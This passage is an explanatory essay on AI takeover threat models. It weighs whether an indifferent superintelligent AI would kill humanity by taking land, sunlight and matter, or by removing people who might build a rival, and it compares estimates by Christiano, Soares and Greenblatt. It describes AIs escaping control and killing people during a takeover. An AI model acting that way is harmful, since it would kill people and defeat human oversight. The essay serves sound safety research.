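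The AI would also have plenty of other land. At 10 watts per square metre, the Sahara could supply about 92 terawatts, or 26 times the world's present electricity. But if the AI started with today's electricity supply and doubled it every year, it would outgrow the Sahara in less than five years. Adding all the world's farmland would give it less than three more years. The AI might build on farmland before it had filled the desert, as developers already put solar farms on fields because they are flat, accessible and close to power lines.

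### From indifference to deaths

An AI might gain a lot by taking the sunlight, land and atoms that people use, but people are harmed only if it does so. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it would, because energy, matter and computing power help with almost any goal. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paper clips can both do more with a bigger power supply. Yudkowsky and colleagues credit this point, which AI researchers now call instrumental convergence, to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. They combine it with the claim that a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't make it kind.

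The economist Caplan (2016), a critic of Yudkowsky, agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice". He quotes a summary in which Yudkowsky restates the atoms sentence as the claim that leaving you alive has an opportunity cost. An indifferent AI takes a resource whenever it gains more than it loses by doing so, and it does not count the deaths of the people who needed the resource as a loss. The AI must also be strong enough to overcome their resistance and no longer need them to run its chip factories and power stations. If it took the farmland while it still needed them, it would starve its own workforce.

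If food production stopped, most people would die within a year. The world keeps about 900 million tonnes of grain in stock. At 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram, and with none fed to animals, this would feed 8.2 billion people 2,000 kilocalories a day for a little over six months.

Heat could also kill people. Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. Solar panels mostly use light that would have warmed the ground anyway, but fusion adds new heat to the planet. Even without counting the extra warming from water vapour, heating Earth by 10 °C would take only about 1.9 × 10^16 watts of added heat, or 16 per cent of what the planet now absorbs from the Sun. That is about a thousand times humanity's present energy use, a level that would be reached in ten years if energy use doubled every year. A body has to shed its 97 watts of heat through warm skin and evaporating sweat. In fully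 humid air above about 35 °C, neither works, and even a healthy person resting in the shade would die within hours.

*To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, goes much further and describes an AI boiling the oceans to cool its computers. That would take about 3.7 × 10^27 joules. Earth absorbs that much energy from sunlight in a thousand years, but the Sun emits it in ten seconds, so only an AI with enormous fusion plants or power from space could do this. Everyone would die long before the water boiled.

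An AI may have little reason to stay on Earth when space holds so much more energy and material. A panel orbiting the Sun near Earth gets about 1,360 watts per square metre continuously, seven times the average in a sunny place on the ground. Suppose it weighs one kilogram per square metre and converts 20 per cent of the light. Even if rockets used a billion joules to send each kilogram into space, within about six weeks the panel would generate as much energy as its launch used. This is a good objection to the idea that an advanced AI would fight over farmland for long.

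Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the AI begins on Earth, so leaving the planet's resources unused would slow its expansion. They also expect it eventually to collect most of the Sun's light with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Earth receives only one part in 2.2 billion of that light, but a swarm closer to the Sun would shade the planet, causing crops to fail and the land to freeze. The AI could leave a gap, but the collectors would move around the Sun faster than Earth does, so different collectors would have to keep out of the way at every moment. The swarm's waste heat might also overheat the planet unless the AI directed it elsewhere. If Anyone Builds It concedes that this is probably possible, but it would take effort that an indifferent AI would have no reason to make.

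### People as builders of a rival

Soares gives a second reason for an indifferent AI to kill people, separate from what they eat or what they are made of. People who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could compete with the first. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than protecting everything the AI owns from whatever they might build.

Carl Shulman, one of Yudkowsky's co-authors in 2010, replied that an AI could watch everyone, because several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with the person's own metabolism. This isn't true with the chips of 2026. A single Rubin chip and its equipment use 2,500 watts, about 26 times a person's metabolic rate, and nobody knows how many chips a superintelligent guard would need. At the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for ordinary circuits, a Rubin's computing would take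 about 10 watts, which makes Shulman's claim plausible for an advanced AI. The AI might not need to guard each person to prevent a rival, because building one takes chips, and it could control the few factories that make them more easily than it could control eight billion people.

A weak AI has more reason than a strong one to kill people for fear of a rival. An AI that has only just escaped human control can't yet guard every data centre or chip factory, and people could still switch it off. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, thinks weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover for this reason, or while carrying out threats. He expects people to pose so little danger to a very powerful AI that it would gain almost nothing by removing that danger.

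### The price of sparing people

Christiano began his reply to Soares's essay by asking for numbers, especially how much an AI would gain by killing people. He guessed that the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually have.

The energy needed to keep people alive depends on what is counted. Yudkowsky and Soares use 100 watts for each of 8 billion people, or 800 gigawatts, which covers only the energy in the food. Growing the food indoors would take about 3,900 watts of electricity per person, and growing it on present farmland takes thousands of terawatts of sunlight in total. This table compares each figure with the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10^26 watts.

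| What the AI gives up | Power, in terawatts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in people's food | 0.8 | 1 part in 480 trillion |
| Electricity for indoor crops | 32 | 1 part in 12 trillion |
| Sunlight on present farmland | 9,600 | 1 part in 40 billion |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 174,000 | 1 part in 2.2 billion |

These amounts are large for an AI confined to Earth. The indoor crops would need nine times the world's present electricity supply. The amounts become negligible only for an AI that can build in space on a huge scale.

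Such an AI would lose more by waiting than by giving up power. If it has to slow its growth to keep Earth habitable, its first probes leave later, and the expansion of the universe will have carried some galaxies out of reach. A probe that left now at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 16.5 billion light-years away. Each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light-year, and volume depends on the cube of distance, so the share lost per year is

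3 ÷ 16.5 billion = 1 part in 5.5 billion.

A month's delay would mean losing one part in 66 billion. Christiano thinks a month is more likely than a year, and that if progress were as fast as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the delay would be only hours or days. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, also expects less than a month. He considers that keeping people alive in shelters would take fewer resources than preserving the natural world, and that keeping only digital copies of their minds would take fewer still, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources. The shelters might somewhat resemble the film's pods, except that the AI would supply energy to the people instead of taking it from them.

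### Whether an AI would care at all

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would give up very little by sparing people, but they don't think this makes it likely to do so. You could keep a pile of forty-one stones in your house with almost no effort, they point out, but you don't, because you have no reason to want one. Most people also never bother to feed the nearest anthill. An AI would spare people only if it preferred this to anything else it could do with the 800 gigawatts.

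A simple model makes the disagreement clear. Let c be the share of its resources that an AI loses by sparing people. Let ε (epsilon) be the value it places on their survival, as a fraction of the value it places on having all those resources. It then spares them if

ε > c.

For an indifferent AI, ε is zero, and people die however small c is. Greenblatt agrees that if AIs had all the power and no motive, internal or external, to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But if c is a billionth, an AI that cared about people only a millionth as much as about everything else would still spare them.

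Christiano thinks the main question is whether an AI would care about people even slightly, and he complained that Soares's essay did not address this. Sparing people would take so little of an AI's resources that even a weak motive would be enough, and he thinks an AI would quite likely care that much. Humanity spends far more than a trillionth of its income (about $100 a year) on preserving wilderness, on respecting gods that most of those paying don't believe in, and on other minor goals. AI systems learn from what people write and do, and he suspects most minds have messy preferences. He adds that an AI might spare its makers in case it met aliens who would reward it for this, or because it suspected it was in a simulation designed to test how it treated them. Shulman agrees with him almost entirely and adds that people might be useful for trade or science.

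Soares thinks it is possible that aliens would pay for human survival, but not plausible enough to count on, and he dismisses some of the arguments from decision theory as "mumbojumbo". His better reply is that an AI that cared slightly about something like people might not want the people who exist. It could prefer an improved version, just as humans who love nature might change it a great deal to end the suffering of wild animals. He thinks making an AI care in the right way is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving AIs good goals.

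In the model, ε must therefore measure concern for people as they are. Concern for something similar to people could make matters worse for them, as the demand for eggs does for hens. This weakens Christiano's argument but doesn't refute it, because it requires only some chance that an AI's concern is of the right kind. Soares doesn't claim certainty either. He said his essay concerned only a truly indifferent AI, and that the case for human extinction needs a separate argument that AIs will be indifferent.

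Greenblatt put numbers on the whole question, while calling his notes speculative and "pretty low-effort". Supposing that AIs have taken over, he gives an 85 per cent chance that they have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough. People therefore survive the AIs' industrial growth with a probability of about

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.

He then allows for AIs that care a good deal about people or don't want rapid growth, and estimates a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. When he adds deaths in the takeover itself and AIs that actively want people dead, his estimate of the chance of extinction rises to about 25 per cent, and his expected death toll is half of humanity.

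Most of this depends on the 85 per cent. A reader who commented on the notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at 10 to 15 per cent, mainly because he thought AIs that had learned to value people properly would not take over. Using 12.5 per cent, the midpoint of his range, in the same multiplication gives people a 10 per cent chance of surviving industrial growth. No experiment has measured what a superintelligent AI would care about, so there is little reason to be confident in either number.

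A small motive would also fail if the AI were in a hurry. Suppose that two rival AIs each double their industry every two months, and that one of them pauses for a month to protect people. It falls to

2^(−1/2) = 0.71

of its rival's size, so the pause costs it 29 per cent of its strength. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for people to die after a takeover, more likely than an AI that doesn't care at all. An impatient AI, which values resources today much more than resources next year, would also find a month expensive, although Greenblatt notes that such an AI would have less interest in taking over and more in making a deal with people. And some AIs might care slightly but never get round to doing anything about it, as people and organisations often fail to do cheap things that matter very little to them.

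### AIs that do not want more

This argument assumes an AI that wants as many resources as it can get. Several readers of Soares's essay objected that an AI may want nothing unless somebody gives it a goal, and many goals need few resources. A program that keeps a warehouse at 20 °C needs a few kilowatts and would gain little from covering the neighbouring farms with solar panels. Extra resources might make a breakdown less likely, but the benefit soon becomes too small to justify the effort, unless the program puts an extreme value on certainty.

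Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that many AIs would tend to maximise some goal, and that competition would favour AIs that put their resources into making more of themselves. The claim about competition is more convincing, because it doesn't require every AI to seek more resources. If a thousand AIs stay as they are and one keeps expanding, that one will eventually own nearly everything, unless the others stop it.

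Today's AI systems are weak evidence for or against the view that an AI would be indifferent to people. One reader asked Soares why language models, which seem to care about people, didn't count against his view. He answered that a model can predict what a caring person would write without caring itself. That is a fair point about what models write, but a model can equally write like a ruthless maximiser without being one.

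According to Redwood Research's notes, AIs that are content with what they have would be only modestly reassuring. If several AIs hold power and even some of them want rapid growth, rapid growth will happen unless they all agree to limit it or the others fight to prevent it. An AI with no wish to grow could also kill people as a side effect of whatever else it was doing.
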